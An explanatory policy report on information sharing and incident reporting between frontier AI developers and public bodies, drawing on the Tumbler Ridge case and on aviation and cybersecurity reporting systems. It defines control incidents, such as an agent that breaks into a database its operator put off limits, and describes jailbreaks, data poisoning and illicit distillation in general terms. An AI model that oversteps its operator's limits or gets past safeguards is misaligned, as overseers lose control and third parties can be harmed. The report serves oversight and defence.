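# What AI developers can contribute to public governance forums: lessons from deployment on cybersecurity, misuse and system resilience

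## What developers learn from running AI systems, and who could use it

Frontier developers are companies that train and run AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Some of their knowledge comes from designing the models. They also gain operational knowledge by testing the models, running them for customers and monitoring what happens. This includes who tries to misuse the models, which safeguards fail, and what AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) do when they overstep their instructions. Public governance forums are publicly mandated bodies that develop rules and shared responses, such as regulators, legislatures, standards bodies and international boards. They have little operational knowledge of their own and mostly get it when a company volunteers it, the law forces a company to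 disclose it, or a journalist uncovers it.

A case from Canada shows how much the two views can differ. On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and the company had closed it after human review but had not told the police. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). The letter also disclosed a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

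The province's privacy commissioner has had much less information. According to CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the commissioner's office asked OpenAI in February for its policies and for the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, but the company did not comply. The office opened an investigation in June and issued an order in September, which OpenAI was contesting in court by the end of October. National politicians relied on press reports. *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes Prime Minister Mark Carney's promise of action that autumn, which followed media reports suggesting that ChatGPT had coached the shooter. OpenAI could check that suggestion against its own records, but the commissioner still could not do so eight months after first asking for the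 shooter's interactions.

### Six kinds of operational knowledge

A developer's records contain more than conversations with dangerous users. The table sorts operational knowledge by subject, because the subject largely determines who could use it and what harm careless disclosure might do.

| Kind of knowledge | Who could act on it | Main dangers in passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns of misuse and banned accounts | Police, cyber agencies, online platforms, other developers | Loss of user privacy; legal liability |
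| Attacks on models and their safeguards | Other developers, cyber agencies, standards bodies | Help to attackers |
| Software flaws that models find | The software's maintainers, cyber agencies | Help to attackers before a repair exists |
| Unintended actions by agents | AI regulators, standards bodies, customers, other developers | Legal liability; loss of trade secrets |
| Outages and faulty releases | Customers, sector regulators such as bank supervisors | Legal liability; clues for attackers about weak points |
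| Aggregate usage | Legislatures, sector regulators | Loss of trade secrets; collusion; loss of privacy where groups are small |

Misuse records sometimes contain the attackers' own plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably run from China, whose operators posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The resulting posts on X were public, but OpenAI could also read work reports that the operators had asked ChatGPT to write and polish, in which they discussed building believable personas on Facebook, keeping backup accounts and escaping detection. Facebook's security staff could use that detail, while a legislature investigating foreign influence would need only the outline. This information also matters to other developers, because attackers may use different companies' models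 at different stages of an operation, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out.

Information of this sort, about attackers, their methods and their targets, is called threat intelligence, and it can be useful without naming any users. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams rely on. All 13,873 observations fitted the catalogue, but it had no entry for the behaviour that Guru, Moix and Klein considered most dangerous, in which an AI agent links the stages of an attack and chooses the next step with no human involved. The catalogue's maintainers can address that gap. The sample is a poor guide to how common each technique is, because the study used accounts chosen for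 having enough detail to classify. It still gives outsiders far more to work with than a bare total, such as the 690,000 accounts that Anthropic (2025) reported banning in the first half of 2025, a figure that more abuse, better detection or stricter rules could all explain.

Some users attack the model itself. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards. Data poisoning plants harmful material in a model's training data. Illicit distillation trains one model on another's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes actors who continuously test the company's safeguards. Its cases run from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one, a distillation case, involved the company's Fable or Mythos-class models. A rival developer that learns of a new jailbreak can try it on its own model the same day, and a standards body can add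 the method to a test.

Models also find flaws in other people's software. Guru and colleagues describe Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting them. A company that runs such a model on widely used programs will soon have a list of unrepaired weaknesses. The programs' maintainers need that list first. Security researchers customarily follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they tell the maintainer privately and publish only after allowing time for a repair. Publication is still risky because, according to Anthropic, opportunistic criminals race to exploit flaws that already have a fix before everyone has installed it. Cyber agencies can give those criminals less time by telling the operators of important systems what to update.

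An AI agent can do damage without an attacker. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits, without instruction from the operator or an attacker. For instance, an agent asked to fix a program might break into a database that its operator had put off limits. US federal guidance of October 2026 formally defines the term. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that misalignment incidents fall largely outside existing response frameworks, with no clear way to detect, attribute or remedy them. Their agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, is by researchers at the security firm Irregular, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere. Outsiders also need to know what the agent was being used for. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) makes this point about models that companies use in-house, where misbehaviour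 matters more in a model producing training data for its successor than in one doing routine office work.

Outages and faulty releases are more familiar problems. When a model service fails or an update behaves worse than the previous version, a customer may see only that its product has stopped working. The developer can look for the cause and apply most of the remedies. Gekker and colleagues mention rolling back to a known-safe version, cutting off access and restricting what agents may do. A bank supervisor would want to know how many banks depend on the same model and how long a rollback takes.

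Aggregate usage data may be the most useful kind to a legislature. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes between data on where organisations use models, by sector and region, data on how people use particular applications, and data on actual harm. Anthropic and OpenAI have published anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure across the industry remains limited. A developer's own records contain limited information about harm, because harm mostly happens outside the developer's systems. OpenAI could read the influence operators' prompts, but it had to look at X to learn that hardly anyone had responded to the posts. For a second group of accounts, it could not establish which institution the operators worked for. Police or a platform might have known, so developers also have their own reasons to want an exchange of information.

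### What could go wrong

Some findings are dangerous to share. A working jailbreak is a set of instructions that attackers can follow, and a warning precise enough for defenders to use is often useful to attackers too. Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions tools and resources too sensitive for public release. The Forum, an industry-funded non-profit through which leading AI developers cooperate on safety and security, hopes to distribute them in restricted form. But restricting material prevents the wider public from checking it. A store of unpublished weaknesses is also worth stealing, so Gekker and colleagues want any sharing system to have strong security.

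Privacy is different because the right way to protect users depends on who receives the information. A standards body doesn't need users' names, but a warning to the police is useless without them. In the letter, O'Leary describes deciding when to refer a user to the police as a hard judgment between the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and the safety of people whom one of them may threaten. A low threshold would send many harmless conversations to the police. O'Leary also concedes that the old criteria were too rigid, since a user planning violence may never mention a target, a method and a date in the chat.

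Trade secrets are easier to handle. A description of how a company uses its models internally can reveal its research priorities, and figures on computing power might spur competitors to race. If a company cannot safely summarise its computing figures, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends disclosing them to third parties under a confidentiality agreement, or to regulators in unpublished reports. That seems workable where the regulator has the staff to read the reports.

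Legal liability is harder because the company's interests conflict with those of injured people. If a company records a danger it noticed, that record is also evidence that it knew. Several victims and families from Tumbler Ridge have sued OpenAI, and the Government of British Columbia (2026) has been exploring legal action over what it calls the company's "documented failure to notify law enforcement". DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police. Lawyers at other companies have probably become more cautious about what their companies put in writing. Gekker and colleagues suggest liability protection for good-faith reporting. This is a form of safe harbour, a legal promise that all or part of a report won't be used against the company that made it. If the promise is too broad, it deprives people with sound claims of evidence.

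Sharing information can also raise concerns under competition law, because rivals who know one another's release dates, prices or spending on computing can compete less hard without ever signing an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats the exchange of competitively sensitive information as an antitrust concern alongside price fixing, market division and limits on output. Felstead worries more that fear of the law deters harmless cooperation, even where the fear has little basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on what they would permit. The risk is much greater when companies compare usage by industry, which reveals a lot about their commercial plans, than when they compare jailbreaks, which reveals almost nothing about those plans.

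### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use "information sharing" to mean a company passing any safety information to someone else. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of 12 May 2026, separates three activities. The Forum presented the same distinctions two days later at a workshop of the US standards agency, NIST (2026).

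Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, intended to help them learn and prevent harm. It is usually voluntary, and everyone is expected to give information as well as receive it. The Forum runs a voluntary agreement of this type among its member companies. In other industries, firms often exchange threat intelligence through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for their sector.

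Incident reporting requires a company to notify a designated authority within a set time after an incident occurs. A law, regulation or agreement defines what counts as an incident. Information goes only from the company to the authority, for the purpose of oversight. Incident response is the work of containing the incident, repairing the damage and recovering. The company's engineers, lawyers and security staff lead this work in real time, and who shares what information with whom depends on the case.

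When a developer discovers a jailbreak that makes its model write working malware, warning competitors counts as sharing. If criminals have already used the jailbreak and the damage crosses a legal threshold, the developer must report the incident to the authority. Closing the criminals' accounts and fixing the safeguard are part of response, and the developer has to do both whether or not anyone files a report.

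The Forum mainly warns about information-sharing arrangements that trigger reporting duties. A company that finds something odd does not yet know whether it matters. If telling other companies might count as admitting a reportable incident, with a deadline and perhaps a penalty, its lawyers will advise waiting until the facts are clear. By then, an early warning has lost most of its value. Near misses, events that caused no incident but foreseeably could have, are the least likely to be shared because a company can usually keep quiet about them without anyone noticing. The Forum would generally keep near-miss reporting voluntary and require reports only for precisely defined events, partly because an authority that receives a report on every anomaly will struggle to find the serious ones.

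This argument rests on incentives, and the Forum offers no measured case of AI companies withholding information for this reason. Its members would also be subject to the reporting duties, so narrow duties suit them. The argument is still plausible, but it gives much less support for narrow compulsory reporting than for keeping the compulsory and voluntary channels separate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses that a purely voluntary system tends to leave a gap between what industry knows and what government knows, and favours collecting reports from users as well as developers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and considers thresholds for compulsory reporting together with voluntary channels.

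The Tumbler Ridge case fits none of the three activities well. A referral in June 2025 would have been a one-way communication to an authority, like an incident report, but made before any incident. The privacy commissioner's order belongs to another category, missing from the Forum's scheme, in which the public body decides what it needs and demands it.

The value of a disclosure therefore depends on what the company passed on, to whom, under what protection, and what changed as a result. The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. OpenAI gave the police the second account when it discovered it, and at the ministers' request it promised direct points of contact for Canadian law enforcement. O'Leary also wrote that under its present rules the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. But the letter, dated sixteen days after the attack, says OpenAI had revised its referral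 criteria "several months ago", so the talks with ministers did not produce that revision, though they may have produced the contact points.

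## How aviation and computer security share accounts of failure

Aviation and computer security have had decades to work out how to persuade people to report failures that might embarrass or incriminate them. In American aviation, the effort began after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, on 1 December 1974, killing everyone aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

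### A pilot's report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Its weakness was that pilots had to admit mistakes to the body that could fine them or suspend their licences. That August the FAA agreed to let NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, collect and analyse the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA cannot regulate or punish anyone in aviation. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, it also wanted the reports for its own research on human error, so it had a reason to do the job well. The FAA pays for the system. Under the FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for any report and NASA will not hand one over, with exceptions for crimes and accidents.

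NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives a small example from 2023 of what the system can do. Aircraft waiting their turn sometimes fly a loop, called a holding pattern, near the Gipper radio beacon in airspace that Chicago's control centre manages. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed the loop running in opposite directions, so a crew following its own chart could have turned the opposite way from what the controller expected.

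Anyone who notices such a thing can fill in a form, online or on paper. The top of the form, called the identification strip, holds the reporter's name and contact details. Within five working days, two analysts read the report and decide how urgent it is. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They combine reports about the same event into one record. NASA keeps the name for a while because the analysts may telephone the reporter to clear up a detail. It then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. Staff delete anything else that could identify the reporter or other people involved, and destroy the original report. A coded, anonymous account goes into a database that the public can search.

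The analysts send a warning straight away if a report describes a hazard that someone ought to fix. Time-critical hazards go into an Alert Bulletin and the rest into a "For Your Information" notice, again without names. The Gipper discrepancy became notice 112 of 2023. An FAA charting office confirmed it, said it was telling the Chicago centre and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. Another notice that year led Los Angeles airport to promise a larger painted cross on pavement that crews could mistake for a taxiway. A third, about Charlotte, turned out to concern a ramp controller's wrong instruction, which the airport already knew about. NASA cannot order repairs and relies on the recipients to make them.

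Alerts are rare. By the end of 2023 the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. Most reports are useful only for research, in bulk, or as anonymous stories in a monthly newsletter for pilots. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans idle talk during critical phases of flight, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The database also cannot show how common a problem is because, as NASA's *Data Derived from ASRS Reports* warns, the reports are voluntary and uncorroborated.

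The immunity is limited. The FAA will not use a report against the person who filed it. If it learns of the same violation from another source, it can still investigate and make a formal finding. It will waive any fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person has had no finding against them in the previous five years, and the date stamp on the returned strip shows that the report reached NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. It does not remove the names from these reports.

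These terms give honest pilots a good reason to report quickly without protecting reckless ones. They also do very little harm to injured people's interests, because the waiver covers only the FAA's penalties and doesn't affect private lawsuits. A safe harbour for AI companies would have to cover private lawsuits as well to ease the companies' fear of them.

### Airlines, unions and the regulator choose together

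The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), founded in 1997, brought together the organisations that could act on safety data. American airlines had recently had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, killing 841 people, and a White House commission wanted the fatal accident rate cut by 80% within ten years. Members included Boeing, Airbus, the airlines' trade association, unions of pilots and air traffic controllers, the FAA and the Department of Defense. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, wrote in AeroSafety World (2007) that each member sent someone senior enough to commit the organisation to action. He added that representatives could speak freely in confidence, and that sensitive data was shared outside the group only if its owner agreed.

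CAST started with the types of accident that killed most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground. An analysis team studied ten well-documented crashes from several countries, wrote out the sequence of events in each and marked every point where something went wrong. It then proposed 106 remedies, each scored for its likely effect. A different team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and workable in daily operations, how soon it could be ready, whether it needed a long rule-making process and whether the public would accept it. The process led to eight projects.

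As other teams worked through landing accidents, loss of control, turbulence and runway collisions, their projects began to compete for money, so CAST set up a permanent data group to rank them. The group scored each past accident for severity and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 accidents as only 13.9 "full planeload equivalents", a measure in which a crash that kills half the people aboard counts as half a planeload. A common but survivable type of accident can therefore rank below a rare one that kills everybody. By October 2007 CAST had adopted 65 projects and completed 40 of them.

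It is hard to know how many lives this saved. The data group estimated that the projects had removed 73% of the fatality risk by the end of the government's 2007 financial year, at a cost to government and industry of $540 million over 13 years. But that figure comes from the model used to rank the projects. It is an estimate, by the organisation that chose the projects, of how much of the risk in past accidents they should have removed. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the actual risk in US commercial aviation fell by a similar amount, 83%, between 1998 and 2008, and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities".

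Flying was also getting safer before CAST existed. MIT News reports that, by Arnold Barnett of MIT's calculations, the worldwide risk of death per passenger boarding has halved roughly every decade since 1968–1977, when one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings. Barnett's earlier study, also covered by MIT News, found one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 and one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007. Between 1998 and 2008, the American risk fell to 17% of its starting level, about a third of the 50% that the worldwide trend would have given.

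CAST cannot take credit for all of that difference either. It began work after an unusual run of crashes, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did. New equipment also helped. AeroSafety World (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working terrain awareness and warning system, which alerts the crew to ground ahead, had ever had a controlled flight into terrain accident. CAST's plan included this system, but the FAA also required it, so airlines would have installed it anyway, perhaps more slowly. On the other hand, CAST also influenced the worldwide trend, because other countries copied its measures. China alone committed to 27 of them.

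My best reading of these numbers would be too precise if it were a percentage.

CAST probably deserves credit for a good part of the extra fall. It got competitors, unions and a regulator to agree on a ranked list of measures and carry out most of them within a decade.

### Warnings that stayed apart

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Warnings had been accumulating for years. In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB's chairwoman gave Congress the investigators' analysis. Between February 2020 and October 2024, pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport through their airlines' reporting programmes, and other systems held more reports. Automatic position data showed far more encounters than pilots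 reported. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month.

No single organisation put the safety data together. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, listed six reporting systems and four sources of position data, with different rules about who could see them. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, had no access to the main measurements of how close aircraft came to one another. The Army did not take part in the FAA's programme for pooling safety data. Helicopter operators were largely unaware that their aircraft had been setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

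The FAA had access to most of the data and still missed the danger. One of its systems flagged 874 events in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classed none of them as a near midair collision. According to Homendy, the reviewers focused much more on broken rules than on risk. The FAA also had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter, which made it hard to compare airports or track trends. A group at the control tower had identified the risk and proposed moving or eliminating part of the helicopter route, but FAA management resisted. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB cited the failure to review available data and the failure to act on recommendations.

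Better access would have helped the airline and the Army more than the FAA, whose own staff had already told it about the route. The NTSB's remedies address both access and definitions. It wants the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of such encounters, and promptly tell everyone involved.

### Sharing centres and traffic lights

Computer security teams have to assume that attackers will read any warning they publish. If a bank announces which network address an intruder is using, the intruder can switch to another. Security teams therefore share much of their threat intelligence in closed groups, the best known of which are the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs).

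A presidential directive of 1998 encouraged American industries to set up centres for sharing information about security threats, and the banks founded theirs the following year. Suppose a bank finds a fraudulent email carrying malicious software. Its analysts extract the indicators of compromise (technical traces such as the sender's network address and the file's digital fingerprint) and send them to the centre without any customer details. The centre's staff compare them with what other members have sent, withhold the bank's name if necessary, and pass them on. The other banks can then block the address and search their own systems for the file. Members benefit directly because the same criminals tend to attack many banks with the same tools.

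The sender also needs a way to control where a warning goes next. Many security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The 2022 version has the following labels.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual recipients |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
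| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients of the organisation who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

A company could mark the technical details of an attack RED and a summary of how to defend against it GREEN. The labels have no legal force of their own. They work because a recipient who ignores a label may not get the next warning. This threat is strongest in groups whose members deal with one another often.

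### The 2015 Act

Companies' lawyers had long worried about the consequences of sharing threat information, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2025) explains that the law allows the federal government to collect and distribute this information, and companies to share it voluntarily with the government and one another. The Act covers "cyber threat indicators", which describe an attack or a weakness that an attacker could use, and "defensive measures". Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

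A company that follows the Act's rules for sharing information gets several protections. Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing, and competitors can exchange indicators without breaching antitrust law. Orrick's *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill* (2026) lists both protections. Journalists and rivals cannot obtain the shared material from the government through a public-records request. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* adds that sharing does not automatically waive legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. The Act also restricts regulators from using the shared material to bring enforcement actions over a company's lawful activities.

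Some AI findings would probably qualify, because the Act's definition of an indicator includes methods of defeating a security control. A jailbreak that lets criminals produce malware is arguably such a method. A developer's concern that a user is planning a shooting has nothing to do with computer security, so the Act would not help with a case like Tumbler Ridge. A control incident falls somewhere between these two cases.

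Legal protection alone has not produced much sharing with the government. The Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a service that lets computers exchange indicators within minutes. In June 2018 the news outlet Nextgov reported that only six organisations outside the federal government were contributing, although about 190 were receiving the data. In September 2024 the department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the service had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. Much of the drop came from one federal agency that stopped contributing over security concerns, and the department had no plan for recruiting new contributors. Firms also share through ISACs, commercial services and private conversations, so the audit is much better evidence about the government's service than about the Act as a whole.

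The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. An extension brought it back into force on 12 November. The lapse was a rough, unplanned test of how much sharing depended on the Act. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015* (2025) noted that companies faced legal ambiguity during the gap about taking part in ISACs at all. Yet the effect on actual sharing appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly (2026). Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC, welcomed the extension in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*, which noted that others wanted a longer or permanent one.

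This may mean that firms share for their own protection and need the law less than they claim. It may also mean that six weeks is too short a test, particularly if lawyers expected Congress to renew the Act. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that, after a second lapse of a few days, Congress renewed the Act on 3 February 2026 and applied the renewal retroactively from 30 September 2025. Companies that had kept sharing without protection could not have known that Congress would do this.

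The Act still depends on short-term extensions. A stopgap funding law moved its expiry to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long renewal is stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists that it include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

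### A review board with industry members

Indicators help defenders block an attack, but they seldom explain why a company was vulnerable. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled loosely on the NTSB, to provide such explanations. It started work in February 2022 with about 15 members, some from federal agencies and others who kept their jobs at companies such as Google, Verizon and the security firm Palo Alto Networks. Unlike the NTSB, the board sat inside a government department, had no full-time investigators of its own and could not compel anyone to give evidence.

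Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Microsoft. In May and June 2023, hackers whom the board linked to China broke into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and used it to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. State Department staff noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The board concluded that it was preventable, and blamed a series of avoidable errors and a corporate culture that gave security too little priority. It made 25 recommendations to Microsoft, other cloud companies and the government.

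The inquiry also corrected a mistake in the public account. In September 2023 Microsoft had said that the hackers probably got the key from a file saved after a system crash. The company later realised that it had no evidence that such a file contained the key, but it did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Customers who relied on Microsoft's disclosure would have been misinformed for months. In June 2024 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report.

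Smith also objected to the presence of Microsoft's competitors on the board. Google sells rival email and cloud services, and one of its executives was the board's deputy chair. That executive stood aside from the Microsoft review, but industry members could still benefit from the board's choice of subjects or be reluctant to criticise their customers. At a Senate hearing in January 2024, outside experts had already called for greater independence and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid because the people who understand large cloud systems usually work for companies that run them or sell to those that do. Full-time investigators would reduce the conflict, but they would require more public money and have less current knowledge.

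The Cyber Safety Review Board did not last long enough to try this. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the acting homeland security secretary ended the memberships of all the department's advisory committees. The board was then investigating intrusions into American telephone networks by a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon, and had not yet reported.

### Which of these conditions AI has

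ASRS draws on a very large number of people doing similar work. Thousands of crews fly the same types of aircraft to the same airports, so what confuses one crew is likely to confuse another. Having so many crews also helps protect the person reporting, because an account without a name could have come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their models differ, so a detailed account of how a model misbehaved would often reveal whose it was, even with every name removed. Anonymity therefore protects an AI developer much less than it protects a pilot.

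The businesses that use the models are a closer match. Thousands of them run the same few systems, much as airlines fly the same few aircraft, and they have less reason than the developer to keep quiet about a fault. A reporting system open to them could also protect individual reporters more easily. Developers share some problems too, because attackers try similar methods on different companies' models. Several groups have proposed an ISAC for AI, and the case for one is therefore stronger for attacks than for faults peculiar to one model.

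AI developers ban accounts and block attempted jailbreaks every day, so they have many small events to study, but they have much less evidence about which ones precede serious harm. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) could test a proposed remedy against ten years of crashes, many of which had an investigator's report. Its first analysis team still needed about a year, from autumn 1997 to November 1998, and it was studying aircraft that would remain in service for decades. A frontier AI developer may replace a model before a similar team finishes. Developers will probably have to accept faster and rougher analysis, and findings about safeguards or working practices will stay useful longer than findings about a particular model.

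Part of the field has agreed categories. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue covers most of what human attackers do with AI, and US guidance now defines a control incident. But reviewers may still apply a definition differently, or check for broken rules without also looking for danger. Anyone who plans to count AI incidents can take the FAA's 874 flagged events near Washington as a warning.

The hardest condition to meet is finding a trusted organization to hold the data. NASA fills this role for pilots because it understands aviation and cannot punish them. The Frontier Model Forum understands AI, but it is funded by the companies whose failure reports it would hold. A regulator is independent of those companies but can fine them. The US government's AI testing centre at NIST comes closest to NASA's position, since it has technical staff and does not regulate, but it is new and its role depends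 heavily on the administration in office. A company's lawyers will also want to know whether a promise of confidentiality will still hold in a lawsuit, perhaps several years after the report. ASRS has kept its promise to pilots for fifty years, but the Cyber Safety Review Board lasted less than three, and the 2015 Act has lapsed twice since September 2025.

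## The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share safety information

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had signed them by July 2024. One commitment was to work towards sharing information, with governments and with one another, about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies also promise to set up or join a forum that would develop common safety standards and "can facilitate" the exchange of information on risks. The text sets no deadline and no minimum amount of information to share. Four of the original seven (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined it in May 2024.

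### What the companies did about their promise

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company met 53% of the criteria. Four of the criteria concerned information sharing.

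| Question | Companies that passed | What usually earned the point |
|---|---|---|
| Does it share non-public safety information with other companies? | 9 of 16 (56.3%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |
| Does it share such information with government? | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | An agreement giving the US AI Safety Institute access to its models |
| Does it belong to a forum on safety standards? | 16 of 16 (100%) | Membership of the institute's consortium |
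| Does that forum share sensitive information on risks? | 7 of 16 (43.8%) | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum |

The criteria excluded commercial partnerships and testimony to Congress, and Meta got no credit here for publishing material about its own models. But a company could pass without any sign that it had ever told a competitor anything. Amazon got its point for sharing with other companies because it belonged to the Forum, which existed to make sharing possible. The evidence also ends three months before the Forum's members signed their agreement. The 56.3% therefore roughly measures how many companies had joined a body through which they could share safety information.

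The figure for governments, by contrast, may be too low. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed, but other companies may have briefed officials privately without publishing anything about it. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments included no way to check whether companies kept them.

### The agreement of March 2025

The Forum announced on 28 March 2025 that all six members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information with one another. Its staff had spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with the members' experts and lawyers. They had also tried out some briefings, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, and when OpenAI published reports on misuse, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other firms.

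The agreement covers information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak or a way of poisoning its training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and the people behind them. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, mounting a cyberattack or acting autonomously. The agreement does not cover ordinary product faults or most user complaints. It also would not cover a case like Tumbler Ridge, unless the user had also attacked the model's safeguards.

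Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use information they receive under the agreement only for safety and security. The Forum's May 2026 issue brief lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Recognise attackers and their technical traces |
| Safe development of models | Train a model to close a known safety gap, including on synthetic examples |
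| Incident response | Prepare procedures for a specific threat |
| Model evaluations | Build tests for dangerous behaviour |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attacks |
| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Spot misuse, odd behaviour and unauthorised access |
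| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems |

The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it does not explain how. The agreement's limits suggest an answer, since none of the three categories includes the prices, release dates or spending plans that concern antitrust lawyers. The third category comes closest to such commercially sensitive information, because a company that warns its rivals about a dangerous new capability also reveals how advanced its unreleased model is. The list of permitted uses reduces this problem, since the recipient's product planners are not supposed to act on the warning.

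The list works much like a licence for intellectual property. A collection of jailbreaks or a set of test questions takes skilled work to produce, and a rival could use it to improve a commercial product. The agreement lets the firm that made it share it for safety work without giving up its commercial value.
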